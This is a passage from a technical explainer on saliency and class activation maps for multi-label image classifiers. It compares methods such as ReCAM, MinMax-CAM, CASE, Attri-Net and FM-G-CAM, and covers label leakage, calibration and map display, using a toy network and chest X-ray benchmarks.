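3. Multiply the feature maps by each label's map, which keeps mainly the features for that label.
4. Pass each set of masked features to a second final layer and train it with CE on that one label.
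5. Continue training the whole network on the sum of the BCE loss and a weighted CE loss.
6. Compute new maps from the weights of the first layer, the second layer or a combination of both.

They measured the masks with mean intersection over union (mIoU), the area shared by the mask and the object divided by the area that either covers, averaged over classes:

| Training | PASCAL VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
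| BCE | 48.8% | 33.1% |
| Softmax CE for all images | 44.6% | 27.9% |
| CE for single-label images, BCE for the rest | 49.4% | 33.4% |
| ReCAM | 54.8% | 34.6% |

Softmax CE on all images divided the target equally among the labels present, so each of three labels had a target of one third. This gave the worst masks. ReCAM did best, but its gain on COCO was only 1.5 points. Multiplying the weights of the two layers worked best on VOC, while using the first layer's weights alone worked best on COCO.

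### Whether the findings conflict

The two papers appear to disagree about which loss gives better maps, but their experiments differ in several ways:

| | *How to Probe* | ReCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Where BCE was worse or better | Better with LRP, Integrated Gradients and LIME | Worse with CAM on single-label photographs |
| Part of the network trained | Final layer only | Whole network |
| Images for comparing the losses | ImageNet, one label each | COCO and VOC, with one or several labels |
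| Main measure | Share of importance in the correct part of a grid | Overlap between a mask and the object |

The difference in measures alone could reverse the order. Suppose a horse covers 20 squares of a grid. One map highlights 8 squares, all on the horse, so 100% of its importance is on the horse, but its intersection over union is 8/20, or 40%. Another map highlights 18 squares on the horse and 10 outside it, so 64% of its importance is on the horse, but its intersection over union is 18/30, or 60%. The first map therefore scores higher on the measure in *How to Probe* but lower on the one Chen and colleagues used.

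This explanation fits part of the evidence. Gairola and colleagues found that BCE made LRP maps more compact, and Chen and colleagues found that BCE maps missed parts of the object. But Chen and colleagues also found that BCE maps spread onto similar classes, which the explanation does not account for. That spreading should also lower a GridPG score.

CAM in one paper is most comparable to Grad-CAM in the other, because the two methods give the same map on an ordinary ResNet apart from scale and ReLU. The results conflict little for the self-supervised networks, where BCE did not consistently improve Grad-CAM. But on the ResNet-50 trained with class labels, the Grad-CAM score rose from 16% with CE to 42% with BCE, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found for CAM. The frozen features, the artificial grid or the measure might explain this difference, but the experiments do not separate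 their effects.

On photographs with several labels, the more relevant case for multi-label classifiers, BCE gave better masks than softmax CE alone, by 4.2 points on VOC and 5.2 on COCO. ReCAM's improvement came from adding CE on features masked for one label at a time, while keeping BCE for the multi-label prediction.

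## Labels that appear together

In the toy photograph, a quarter of the positive evidence for "horse" falls on the person. This kind of leakage, where one label's map assigns importance to another label's object, also occurs in real photographs. David and colleagues show a PASCAL VOC image in which the class activation map for "person" extends onto a train. The classifier may be using one object as evidence for another, the two labels may share a channel, or the explanation method may have blurred the map, and only the last of these is a fault in the map.

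### Three causes of leakage

The toy network uses the person as evidence of a horse, because channel 2 detects the person and has a weight of 1 for "horse". A network is more likely to learn such weights when labels often occur together in its training images. David and colleagues give dining tables and chairs as an example.

Two labels can also share a channel that responds to something their objects have in common. Suppose the toy network had a third channel that detects legs, with a response of 4 on both the horse and the person and a weight of 1 for "horse". It would add 4 to the class activation map for "horse" in both places. The person's legs would then count towards "horse" because the channel responds equally to human and horse legs, not because horses often have riders.

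Blurring comes from the explanation method. Draelos and Carin showed that because Grad-CAM averages gradients, it can highlight a position that has no effect on the logit, except in a network that ends in average pooling and one linear layer. Even in such a network, enlarging the coarse map can spread importance onto a neighbouring object.

### Finding the cause

For a single photograph, a user can separate the three causes as follows:

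1. Hide the person and record the change in the horse logit. If the logit hardly changes, the method has probably blurred the map.
2. If the logit falls, multiply each channel's response on the person by its gradient there, as HiResCAM does, to find which channels supplied the evidence.
3. Run the network on photographs of people without horses and of horses without people. A channel that responds only to people provides context. A channel that responds to both is shared.

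With the extra channel for legs, the horse logit in the toy example is 5, and hiding the person lowers it to 3. The channel that detects people and the channel that detects legs each account for half of the drop, so this leakage has two causes.

The logit is better than the confidence score for this check because a score near 1 may barely move even when the logit changes a lot. An unchanged logit is still not conclusive, since a second person in the photograph might supply the same evidence. It is therefore better to hide every person and to try more than one filler.

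### MinMax-CAM

David and colleagues designed MinMax-CAM to remove leakage by changing the target score. From the logit of label c, it subtracts the average logit of the other labels present:

J_c = z_c − (1/|N|) Σ_(n in N) z_n

N is the set of other labels present and |N| is their number. The method then computes a Grad-CAM map of J_c. If the network ends in average pooling and one linear layer, it can do the same subtraction on the weights, with no backward pass:

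new weight of channel d = w_(c,d) − (1/|N|) Σ_(n in N) w_(n,d)

In the toy photograph, the weights for "horse" are (3, 1) and those for "person" are (−1, 3), so the new horse weights are (4, −2). The class activation map changes from 12 on the horse and 4 on the person to 16 and −8. ReLU removes the negative value, so the person disappears from the horse map.

The definition requires knowing which labels are present. A user without annotations must use the labels the classifier predicts, so changing the decision threshold can change the map. With a threshold of 0.1, the toy classifier would also predict a dog, and the horse weights would become (3.25, −0.5).

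Subtraction also increases the weight of any channel that has a negative weight for "person". Channel 1 has one, so the value on the horse rises from 12 to 16. Similarly, a background channel with a weight of 0 for "horse" and −2 for "person" would get a new weight of 2, and the horse map would highlight the background.

A variant called D-MinMax-CAM avoids this by treating positive and negative weights separately:

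new weight = max(0, w_(c,d)) − (1/|N|) max(0, Σ_(n in N) w_(n,d)) + (1/|C|) min(0, Σ_(i in C) w_(i,d))

C is the set of all labels present, including c. The last term lowers the weight of channels that count against these labels overall. David and colleagues found that these channels often covered the background. In the toy example, the horse weights become (3, −2), so the horse keeps its original value of 12. The background channel gets a weight of −1, and ReLU removes it from the map.

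### Scores for several labels

David and colleagues compared the two versions with CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM on PASCAL VOC 2007 and 2012, COCO 2017, and a 17-label set of satellite images of the Amazon. They tested a ResNet-101 on all four datasets, and a VGG-16 and an EfficientNet-B6 on VOC 2007 only. All three networks had average pooling and a sigmoid output layer.

Their tests multiply the image by the map, which leaves only the highlighted region visible, or by the map's inverse, which hides that region. They record the percentage fall in the label's own score and in the scores of the other labels present, counting any rise as zero. They average the results over labels so that common labels do not dominate. These are the results for ResNet-101 on COCO:

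| Measure | Better if | CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM | MinMax-CAM | D-MinMax-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in own score, only the region visible | Low | 27.4% | 17.6% | 9.6% | 40.2% | 47.4% |
| Fall in other scores, only the region visible | High | 51.5% | 20.6% | 24.5% | 68.0% | 71.9% |
| Fall in own score, region hidden | High | 27.7% | 25.6% | 26.6% | 24.4% | 22.8% |
| Fall in other scores, region hidden | Low | 5.3% | 7.9% | 7.7% | 3.3% | 3.1% |

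MinMax-CAM excludes the other objects better than CAM does, but it also removes more of what supports the label itself. David and colleagues use a harmonic mean to combine the two rows where higher is better into one score, on which MinMax-CAM and CAM tie at 34.1%. On the two rows where lower is better, the combined score is 5.8% for MinMax-CAM and 8.2% for CAM.

The pattern was similar on VOC 2007. With only the highlighted region visible, the other labels' scores fell by 29% to 33% for CAM and by 39% to 44% for MinMax-CAM, depending on the network.

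One result in favour of Score-CAM looks doubtful. For ResNet-101 on VOC 2007, its combined score on the measures where lower is better is 2.20%, just ahead of D-MinMax-CAM at 2.21%. But Score-CAM's two component results are 10.8% and 3.4%, which have a harmonic mean of 5.2%. Averaging over labels can bring the combined score below the harmonic mean of the two results, but by at most 13% for the other four methods.

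Score-CAM was also far slower. It took about 16 hours on VOC 2007, while each of the other methods took less than 30 minutes.

### Why horse, or why horse rather than person

The trade-off seen on COCO also appears in the toy network. This example assumes that dimming part of the image reduces the channel responses there in proportion. The MinMax-CAM map for "horse" leaves only the horse visible, which lowers the horse score by 8% and the person score by 69%. The CAM map also leaves the person visible, at a third of normal brightness, and lowers the horse score by 4% and the person score by 43%.

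MinMax-CAM lowers the horse score more because the classifier uses the person as evidence for the horse, as the occlusion table showed. The cleaner MinMax-CAM map leaves out this evidence, which the original map includes.

The MinMax-CAM values before ReLU average 2. Adding the difference in biases, −1, gives 1, the amount by which the horse logit exceeds the person logit. Unlike the other map, this one therefore explains "why horse rather than person", as the softmax contrasts did. But the sigmoid classifier scores each label separately, and a user who asks "why horse" needs to see that the person contributed to the horse logit.

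David and colleagues' networks all end in average pooling and one linear layer, so their CAM maps are exact on the feature grid before ReLU. Any leakage in these maps comes from context, shared channels, or pixels outside a cell that influenced its response. MinMax-CAM removes this leakage from the map but not from the classifier. That could help someone outline objects, which David and colleagues leave for future work, but it would mislead someone checking the classifier for an unwanted shortcut.

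David and colleagues make a related point about increase in confidence, the share of cases in which a label's score rises when only the highlighted region is visible. Unlike softmax scores, sigmoid scores are not normalized against each other, and in an ideal classifier, removing one object should not affect another label's score. In the toy network, hiding the horse raises the person score only because channel 1 has a negative weight for "person". The metric would count this rise as a success for the map, even though an ideal classifier would not link the two labels in this way.

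On COCO, Score-CAM had the highest rate of increase in confidence, at 45%, compared with 30% for CAM and 23% for MinMax-CAM. Given this objection, we can't tell from these figures which map is best.

### When both labels rely on the same region

MinMax-CAM assumes that different labels rely on different regions. In VOC 2007, television monitors often appear with chairs. David and colleagues show an image where the evidence for these two labels overlaps, so subtraction ruins the map. The same problem would occur in the toy network if the person weights were (3, 3), so that the horse counted strongly towards both labels. The new horse weights would be (0, −2), and the horse map would be blank even though the horse supplies most of the evidence for the horse label.

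David and colleagues try to prevent this by training the classifier so that labels share fewer channels. For each channel, they apply a softmax to its weights across all labels and multiply each weight by its softmax value. The channel's largest weight stays almost unchanged, and its other weights shrink towards zero. Applying this once to the toy network changes the horse weights from (3, 1) to (2.73, 0.11), so the value on the person falls from 33% of the peak to 4%.

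In the monitor example, the retrained network gave clearer maps. Its labels also shared fewer of their most important channels. Classification F1 rose from 84.3% to 85.9% on VOC 2007 but fell from 75.6% to 74.2% on COCO. Ordinary CAM maps did not consistently get better at excluding other objects. When only the highlighted region was visible, the retrained network's scores for the other labels fell by less on three of the four datasets, including COCO, where the drop went from 51.5% to 47.0%.

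Other researchers have changed the training images instead. According to David and colleagues, one group removed images with labels that often occur together and got mixed results, while another pasted objects into unfamiliar scenes.

### Maps that barely change with the class

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested whether a method's map changes when the user switches to another class:

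1. Compute maps for the classifier's highest-scoring and second-highest-scoring classes on the same image.
2. Select the brightest 5% of pixels in each map.
3. Calculate the proportion of selected pixels that the two maps share.
4. Repeat for many images and use a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the median overlap is below 50%.

They drew 1,000 validation images at random for each network and kept those that the network classified correctly. On ImageNet, a method passed if its median overlap was significantly below 50%:

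| Method | ConvNeXt-Large | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Score-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Ablation-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| LayerCAM | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| CASE | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

LayerCAM resembles HiResCAM but uses only positive gradients. CASE is Williamson and colleagues' own method.

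Which methods passed on DenseNet depended on the layer. The researchers had used the network's last convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 channels were active per class on average. When they switched to the normalisation layer just before pooling, where roughly a thousand channels were active, only Score-CAM and CASE passed. In a DenseNet, each convolutional layer adds a few channels to those from earlier layers, so the last one supplies only a small part of what the classifier uses. The results for the normalisation layer are therefore more relevant to the classifier's decision.

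A large overlap does not prove that a map is wrong. One of Williamson and colleagues' examples is a green lizard, which can be evidence for both "green lizard" and "American chameleon". The classifiers also use softmax, so a component shared by all the logits could make the maps similar without affecting the predictions. And on a 7 by 7 grid, the brightest 5% of the map is only two or three cells. The test shows that a user often can't tell from the map which class it explains, but it doesn't show whether the method or the classifier is responsible.

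CASE removes the part of a class's gradient that it shares with similar classes. It uses a confusion matrix, a table of which classes the network mistakes for which, to find the classes most often confused with the target. Three such classes are usually enough, according to Williamson and colleagues. It then averages their gradients into ḡ and subtracts the part of the target's gradient g that points in the same direction:

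g_new = g − ( (g · ḡ) / (|ḡ|² + ε) ) · ḡ

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The map is the new gradient multiplied by the channel responses, followed by ReLU.

In the toy network, the horse and person weights have a dot product of 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0, so comparing "horse" with "person" changes nothing and the leakage remains. If the comparison class is "dog", the new horse weights are (0, 1), and the horse map highlights only the person. This map does not overlap with the dog map, which highlights only the horse, so the pair would easily pass the test even though the horse map omits three-quarters of the positive evidence for "horse".

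Williamson and colleagues also hid the pixels that each map scored highest and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. On ResNet, it fell by 0.141 with CASE and 0.136 with Grad-CAM, not a significant difference. On VGG, LayerCAM and Score-CAM caused significantly larger falls than CASE. CASE made the maps more distinct but not clearly more faithful.

All of these tests used datasets with one correct label per image, and Williamson and colleagues acknowledge that CASE may not work as well for multi-label classifiers. One obstacle is the confusion matrix, because a classifier that correctly reports both a horse and a person in an image has not confused them.

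### CLIP on images with several objects

Leakage also occurs in CLIP, which scores an image by how well it matches short texts such as "a photo of a cat". *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents class activation maps for CLIP on photographs with several objects. In one with a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" also covers the dog. In another, the map for "motorcycle" also covers a person, while the map for "person" barely covers that person.

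These are selected examples, but the classification results also suggest that CLIP handles such images poorly. Its mean average precision (mAP), a measure of how well a classifier ranks images for each label, was 36.9% on COCO without further training. A ResNet-101 trained on COCO's labels reached 78.5%. CLIP typically detected about one object per image, although COCO images average 2.9 labels.

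Chen and colleagues suggest that CLIP represents the most prominent object together with its surroundings because it learned from captions that describe whole images. If so, CLIP is using context, but the maps alone do not establish this. The researchers did not report testing whether hiding the dog changed the "cat" score.

They then adapted CLIP without human labels. They scored 20 random crops of each image to find less prominent objects, pasted images together to create scenes with several objects, and trained a small added network with BCE for one pass through the data. On COCO, mAP rose to 72.5% and the average number of detected objects rose to 3.4. In their examples, the new maps also separated the objects better. CLIP's visual encoder stayed frozen, so its grid of features must already have contained much of the information needed to separate them.

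Explanations in words can also describe an object other than the labelled one. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* reports that an earlier method, Text-To-Concept, explained the label "person" in a VOC photograph as "sedan shape". The paper attributes such errors to features that describe the whole image and mostly reflect its dominant content.

### Attri-Net builds the maps into the classifier

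Subtracting one label's map from another does not change the classifier. Attri-Net, by contrast, is a classifier that predicts each label from that label's own map. Sun and colleagues developed it after observing that post-hoc maps of chest X-rays tended to highlight similar regions for every finding, sometimes even when the finding was absent.

For each label, a generator network outputs a map of how every pixel would have to change to remove the finding. Adding the map to the X-ray should produce a realistic image without the finding, and a second network learns to distinguish such images from real ones. A penalty keeps the changes small and has twice the weight for X-rays that do not have the finding.

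The classifier averages the map over blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, so the logistic regression receives a 10 by 10 grid for a 320-pixel X-ray. The generator runs once for each label, because early experiments with one pass for all labels gave poor maps.

*Attri-Net* compares the model with post-hoc explanations of a ResNet-50, and with a B-cos ResNet-50, which also has explanations built in. These are the results for five findings in the ChestX-ray8 dataset:

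| Classifier and explanation | Classification (AUROC) | Class sensitivity | Importance inside the marked area |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with Grad-CAM | 0.778 | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| ResNet-50 with SHAP | 0.778 | 0.434 | 0.278 |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | 0.757 | 0.276 | 0.235 |
| Attri-Net | 0.779 | 0.951 | 0.158 |
| Attri-Net with guidance | 0.774 | 0.965 | 0.327 |

To measure class sensitivity, the researchers place the importance map for an X-ray with a finding in a grid with maps for three X-rays without that finding. The score is the share of the grid's total importance that falls on the X-ray with the finding, so it would be 0.25 if the four maps were indistinguishable. The score does not compare two findings in the same X-ray, so a high score does not rule out leakage between labels.

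Penalizing changes to X-rays without the finding pushes the maps for those X-rays towards blank, which is almost exactly what the test scores highly. Adding the penalty raised class sensitivity from 0.665 to 0.954 but lowered the share of importance inside the marked area from 0.211 to 0.178.

Without guidance, Attri-Net placed a smaller share of its importance inside the areas radiologists had marked for each finding than the B-cos network did on all three datasets. Guidance adds a penalty for importance outside those areas. Most X-rays in ChestX-ray8 have no such marks, so the researchers used a mask that combined known locations from other patients. As in Faruqui and Dubey's training method, each map is compared only with the marks for its own label. Guidance increased the share of importance inside the marked areas, but AUROC on the CheXpert dataset fell from 0.873 to 0.848.

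Attri-Net's main advantage is that its logistic regression uses only information in the map, so each region's contribution to the score is exact at the resolution of the 10 by 10 grid. But the generator is a deep network, and the map does not show which parts of the X-ray led the generator to make a particular change.

Built-in maps can also reveal links between labels. The researchers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to half of the training X-rays with an enlarged heart. The average map for that finding clearly showed the text, and the brightest 10% of its pixels covered 75% of the text. The text also appeared faintly in the average maps for edema, although the researchers had added it only for enlarged hearts. They suggest that this happened because the two findings often occur together. If so, Attri-Net had learned to use the shortcut for enlarged hearts to detect edema as well.

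Attri-Net can't explain a classifier that is already in use, and the 2023 version took up to 72 hours to train. The researchers tested it only on chest X-rays, where organs appear in similar places, and say that learning what to remove may be harder when the layout varies. It is unclear whether it would work on photographs of horses and riders.

*MCANet (2025)* describes another network with built-in maps for each label, designed to assess hurricane damage from drone photographs. In the paper's one example comparison, ordinary CAM on a different network highlighted severely damaged buildings for "minor damage", while MCANet's map did not. But the two networks also made different predictions, as only the one using CAM had wrongly predicted minor damage.

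## Confidence scores and the display of maps

Users usually see an importance map beside the label's confidence score, but the typical colouring hides how strong the evidence was. The toy classifier scores "horse" at 0.95 and "dog" at 0.12, but the brightest points of the two maps look the same on screen.

### Calibration for each label

A classifier is well calibrated for a label if its scores match how often the label is present. Of all photographs with a horse score near 0.95, about 95% should contain a horse. If only 80% do, the classifier is overconfident about horses.

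Each label needs its own calibration check, because errors can cancel between labels. Suppose a classifier gives 100 photographs a horse score of 0.9 and another 100 a dog score of 0.9. If 80 of the first group contain a horse and all of the second contain a dog, the classifier is right 90% of the time overall and looks perfectly calibrated, although its horse scores are too high and its dog scores are too low.

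Calibration can also fail when a classifier is used at a new site. Suppose a finding affects 20% of patients at one hospital and 5% at another, and that X-rays with the finding look the same at both hospitals, and so do X-rays without it. A score of 0.80 that was accurate at the first hospital corresponds to a probability of 0.46 at the second.

One common correction for miscalibrated scores uses separate images to fit two numbers, a and b, for each label, then replaces σ(z) with σ(a·z + b). With a = 0.5 and b = 0, the horse score falls from 0.95 to 0.82 and the dog score rises from 0.12 to 0.27. If the target score is the adjusted logit, every value in a Grad-CAM or HiResCAM map halves, but rescaling for display removes that factor. The displayed map is the same before and after the correction, so a user can't tell from it whether the score beside it is well calibrated.

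### Which labels get a map

The decision threshold normally determines which maps a user sees. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 in the toy classifier removes the person map, although that map has the same peak value as the horse map. Lowering it to 0.1 adds a dog map, even though the image contains no dog.

A low threshold can still be sensible. If scores are well calibrated, reporting a label costs less on average than omitting it when

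p_c > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a finding is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1. Many of the reported findings will then be absent, and the user will see a map for each one. Thresholds can also differ between labels, so a score of 0.3 can count as positive for one finding and negative for another. Showing the threshold next to the score avoids confusion.

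### How normalisation hides weak evidence

In the toy network, the HiResCAM map for "dog" has a value of 0.5 on the horse and 0 everywhere else. Dividing each map by its own maximum turns both this 0.5 and the horse map's peak of 3 into 1, so the two maps are equally bright on the horse. A user could easily conclude that the classifier had found a dog there.

Clinicians may expect the colours to show the strength of the evidence. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study of chest X-ray software, one radiologist valued the heatmap for showing "how much it's suspicious in each spot". A map scaled to its own maximum shows this only relative to other spots on the same map. Another was interested mainly in the heatmap and only a little in the confidence level, which is risky if the heatmap looks the same whether the evidence is strong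 or weak.

The table compares four ways of displaying the toy maps. The first number in each cell is the value on the horse and the second is the value on the person.

| Display | Horse (score 0.95) | Person (score 0.88) | Dog (score 0.12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, each map divided by its own maximum | 1, 0.33 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| ReLU, all maps divided by the largest value | 1, 0.33 | 0, 1 | 0.17, 0 |
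| Signed values, all maps divided by the largest value | 1, 0.33 | −0.33, 1 | 0.17, 0 |
| Contributions to the logit, with the bias | 3, 1, bias −1 | −1, 3, bias 0 | 0.5, 0, bias −2.5 |

A shared scale makes the dog map faint, as it should be. But one very strong label can make all the others hard to see. If the horse map peaked at 30, the person map would reach only 10% of full brightness, even though the person score had not changed. The scale also depends on which labels are included, and comparing different photographs requires a scale fixed in advance.

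Brightness on a shared scale shows evidence, not confidence. If the dog label had evidence of 3 and a bias of −6, its logit would be −3 and its score 0.05, but its map would be as bright as the horse map. Scaling each map so that its peak equals the label's confidence score would correct this, but the colours would then repeat the number beside the map and no longer show how much evidence a region supplied.

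A signed map uses one colour for evidence in favour of a label and another for evidence against it, with a neutral colour at 0. The colour scale needs to be symmetric around 0, here from −3 to 3, or equal amounts of positive and negative evidence will look unequal. Signed maps are harder to read, especially at single pixels, whose sign can depend on the background.

The values in a map have a definite meaning if they add up to the logit and the bias appears beside the map. However, people notice peaks more readily than totals. A user could overlook a hundred faint cells of 0.03 each, even though together they contribute as much as one bright cell of 3.

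Software can't safely force a map's values to add up to the class's score. The dog map's values total 0.5, so making them total −2 without showing the bias would mean multiplying them by −4, which would make the horse appear as strong evidence against a dog.

The choice of colours matters too. Rammuni Silva and Bird (2023), in *FM-G-CAM*, prefer the viridis colour scale to jet, the other common choice for importance maps. They think jet's several bright colours make a map more confusing.

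### Evidence against a label

A classifier may not report a label because something in the image lowers the label's score or because nothing raises it enough. If the toy photograph contained only the horse, the person logit would be −1 and the person score 0.27. The signed person map would be −1 on the horse and 0 elsewhere. In an empty scene, the dog score would be 0.08 and the signed dog map would be 0 everywhere, because only the bias lowers the score. ReLU makes both maps blank, so a user who asks why the classifier did not report a person can't see that the horse lowered the score.

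ReLU can also hide conflicting evidence. Suppose a photograph has a person at bottom right and a horse in each of the other three corners. The person adds 3 to the person logit and each horse subtracts 1, so the logit is 0 and the score is 0.50. An empty scene also scores 0.50, because it has no evidence either way. A signed map distinguishes the two cases. After ReLU and normalisation, the map of the photograph shows only a bright spot on the person, and a user would wonder why the score is only 0.50.

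Some labels describe an absence, such as "no finding" in CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays. No single spot makes a healthy X-ray healthy, so a bright area in a "no finding" map is hard to interpret. In *Exploring LRP and Grad-CAM visualization to interpret multi-label-multi-class pathology prediction*, Ul Alam, Baldvinsson and Wang made maps for correct and incorrect predictions of this label, and they list the display of negative contributions among the points their work raised.

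### Several labels in one picture

Rammuni Silva and Bird designed FM-G-CAM to replace a row of separate maps with one picture. It works as follows:

1. Select the K classes with the highest scores. They used five, and found that three or four also worked well.
2. Compute a Grad-CAM map for each class, without ReLU.
3. At each position, keep the value of the class with the highest value and set the others to 0.
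4. Divide the combined array by its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared values.
5. Apply ReLU and display each class in its own colour.

For the toy network, the horse class has the largest value at top left, and the person class has the largest value at bottom right. Both values are 3, which becomes 0.71 after dividing by √18. The picture shows a horse in one colour and a person in another. It leaves out the dog, the value of 1 that the horse map had on the person, and the −1 that the person map had on the horse.

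The third step can also exaggerate differences. If one class has a value of 2.0 at a position and another has 1.9, only the first appears. In one of Rammuni Silva and Bird's examples, the separate Grad-CAM maps for the top four classes looked alike, but FM-G-CAM showed two separate objects. None of the four classes correctly described the person in the photograph. Rammuni Silva and Bird present the separation as an advantage, but it could come from small differences between nearly identical maps.

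FM-G-CAM has also been recommended for chest X-rays, where one picture could replace all the separate maps. However, findings often overlap in the lungs, and FM-G-CAM hides all but one of them at each position. It also selects a fixed number of classes and ignores the decision threshold, so a healthy patient's X-ray could still be coloured with evidence for five absent findings.

According to Rammuni Silva and Bird, the normalisation makes weaker classes more visible, though it sometimes adds noise. The published formula appears to divide every value by the same number, which would not change the classes' relative brightness, so the extra visibility may come from the software or the colours.

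One study compared FM-G-CAM with Grad-CAM on more than 80,000 COCO photographs, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Insertion and deletion scores were almost identical. FM-G-CAM did better on two correlation measures, but its insertion correlation for the top class was still negative (−0.165, compared with −0.184 for Grad-CAM), which suggests that restoring the highlighted regions tended to lower the class score. The insertion scores were also suspiciously low, averaging about 0.0003 for the top class and 0.0011 for the second, although the most probable of 1,000 classes must have a probability of at least 0.001 on the full image. These results are therefore weak evidence for either method.

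### Structured attention graphs

A single map can't show whether two bright regions are both necessary or whether either would be enough. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, show this with a structured attention graph, a diagram of partly hidden images with the classifier's confidence for each. They build it in four steps:

1. Divide the image into a 7 by 7 grid of patches.
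2. Search for minimal sufficient explanations, which are sets of patches that keep at least 90% of the original confidence but fall below that level if any patch is removed.
3. Choose three sets that overlap as little as possible and place them at the top of the graph.
4. Remove one patch at a time, draw each result below the set it came from, and stop when the confidence falls below 40%.

For the earlier photograph of two dogs, both of which occlusion missed, a structured attention graph would show each dog as a separate sufficient explanation. For the toy photograph, it would show only the horse, which by itself gives a horse score of 0.88, more than 90% of the original 0.95. Because the horse is sufficient alone, the graph would omit the person, even though the classifier also used the person as evidence.

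Shitole and colleagues searched the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and found that 80% had a sufficient explanation of ten patches or fewer, about a fifth of the image. Selecting patches by Grad-CAM value produced such an explanation for only about 50%. They report an average of roughly two explanations per image with no patches in common. But their breakdown shows only one such explanation for 79% of images, which does not fit that average, so alternatives may be less common than they suggest.

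They then tested whether the graphs help people predict a classifier's behaviour. They divided 60 engineering students into three groups and showed one group structured attention graphs, another Grad-CAM maps, and the third maps from I-GOS, a method that optimises a mask. Participants saw two versions of each of ten photographs, with different parts hidden, and chose the one they thought would score higher for the original class. They answered first without an explanation and then with one.

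Participants who saw the graphs gave an average of 8.6 correct answers out of ten. Those who saw the ordinary maps averaged 5.4 with I-GOS and 5.3 with Grad-CAM, barely better than the 5 expected from guessing. They were also about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, while participants who saw the graphs were more confident when they were right.

The graphs took longer to read. Participants could also click on an answer to highlight the parts of the graph that overlapped with it. In a follow-up with 40 new participants, removing either this feature or the graph structure significantly lowered the number of correct answers. Even without the highlighting, the graphs led to significantly better results than either kind of map.

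The comparison favours the graphs because they display the classifier's confidence for partly hidden images, and the questions were about other partly hidden versions of the same images. The comparison still shows that people can see a map and be unable to predict what happens when part of an image is hidden. The photographs had one label each, so a multi-label classifier would need a separate search and graph for each reported label.

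### The chest X-ray benchmark

A benchmark released as a preprint in 2021 and later published in a journal compared maps for multi-label classifiers with radiologists' work. The researchers trained their classifiers on CheXpert and made a separate map for each of ten labels: airspace opacity, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), consolidation, edema, enlarged cardiomediastinum, lung lesion, pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), pneumothorax (air around the lung) and support devices such as pacemakers and tubes.

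Two radiologists outlined the findings in a test set of 668 X-rays. Three others then outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each, as a human standard for comparison. These three knew which findings were present and only had to locate them.

The researchers tested Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients on three kinds of convolutional network. They tested LRP, occlusion, DeepLIFT and Eigen-CAM on one of these, a DenseNet-121. They used an ensemble of 30 networks for each combination. Grad-CAM on the DenseNet generally located findings best, so they compared it with the radiologists on two measures. The first was the overlap between outlines (mIoU), after converting each map into an outline. The second was the hit rate from the pointing game, which they calculated from the brightest pixel for each map and from the chosen points for the radiologists.

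| Grad-CAM compared with radiologists | Overlap (mIoU) | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly worse | 5 of 10 labels | 7 of 10 labels |
| Significantly better | 2 of 10 labels | None |
| Average difference | 24.0% worse | 29.4% worse |
| Difference for lung lesions | 76.2% worse | 65.9% worse |

Grad-CAM had better overlap than the radiologists for atelectasis and consolidation, but its outlines were not necessarily good, since radiologists often disagree about where such findings end. In the first version of the preprint, the overlap for atelectasis was only 0.145 for Grad-CAM and 0.122 for the radiologists.

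A classifier that detected a finding accurately did not necessarily produce a good map of it. The AUROC for support devices was 0.969, but the hit rate was only 0.355. Overlap was worse for small, long or irregularly shaped findings. Grad-CAM's coarse grid probably explains part of this, though the researchers couldn't tell whether the classifier or the explanation method was at fault. Using a single network instead of the ensemble reduced the overlap for all ten labels, so an ordinary classifier's maps might be even worse.

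More confident predictions also had better maps in the benchmark. Overlap rose with the confidence score for every label, with a rank correlation of 0.285 across all labels combined. The researchers suggest that maps may be safer to use when the classifier makes a positive prediction with high confidence.

Part of the relation between confidence and overlap comes from how overlap was measured. According to the first version, a map counted as empty if the confidence score was below a threshold chosen for that label. When the finding was present, a low score therefore meant an overlap of 0, no matter where the original map was brightest. The hit rate avoids this problem because it uses the brightest pixel regardless of the score. In the later version, the hit rate rose with confidence for only four of the ten labels.

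### Maps as a warning of errors

Showing a map beside a score is meant to help users notice when a confident prediction is based on the wrong part of the image. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, for example, paired an abnormality score for X-rays of arms and hands with a black-and-white map so that participants could judge whether the score was based on an appropriate area.

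Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether maps contain this kind of warning. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on ChestX-ray14, then examined 303,768 decisions per model at the training hospital and two other sites, in the USA and Vietnam. Grad-CAM's hit rate was at most 0.575, compared with 0.888 for radiologists. This confirms the benchmark's main result with newer models and at other hospitals.

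To look for errors, the researchers measured how concentrated each map was in a relevant part of the chest, adjusting for the size of that part. For example, a region that covers 20% of the image but contains half of the map's importance has a concentration of 2.5. They then added this measure to an error detector that had used only the classifier's confidence.

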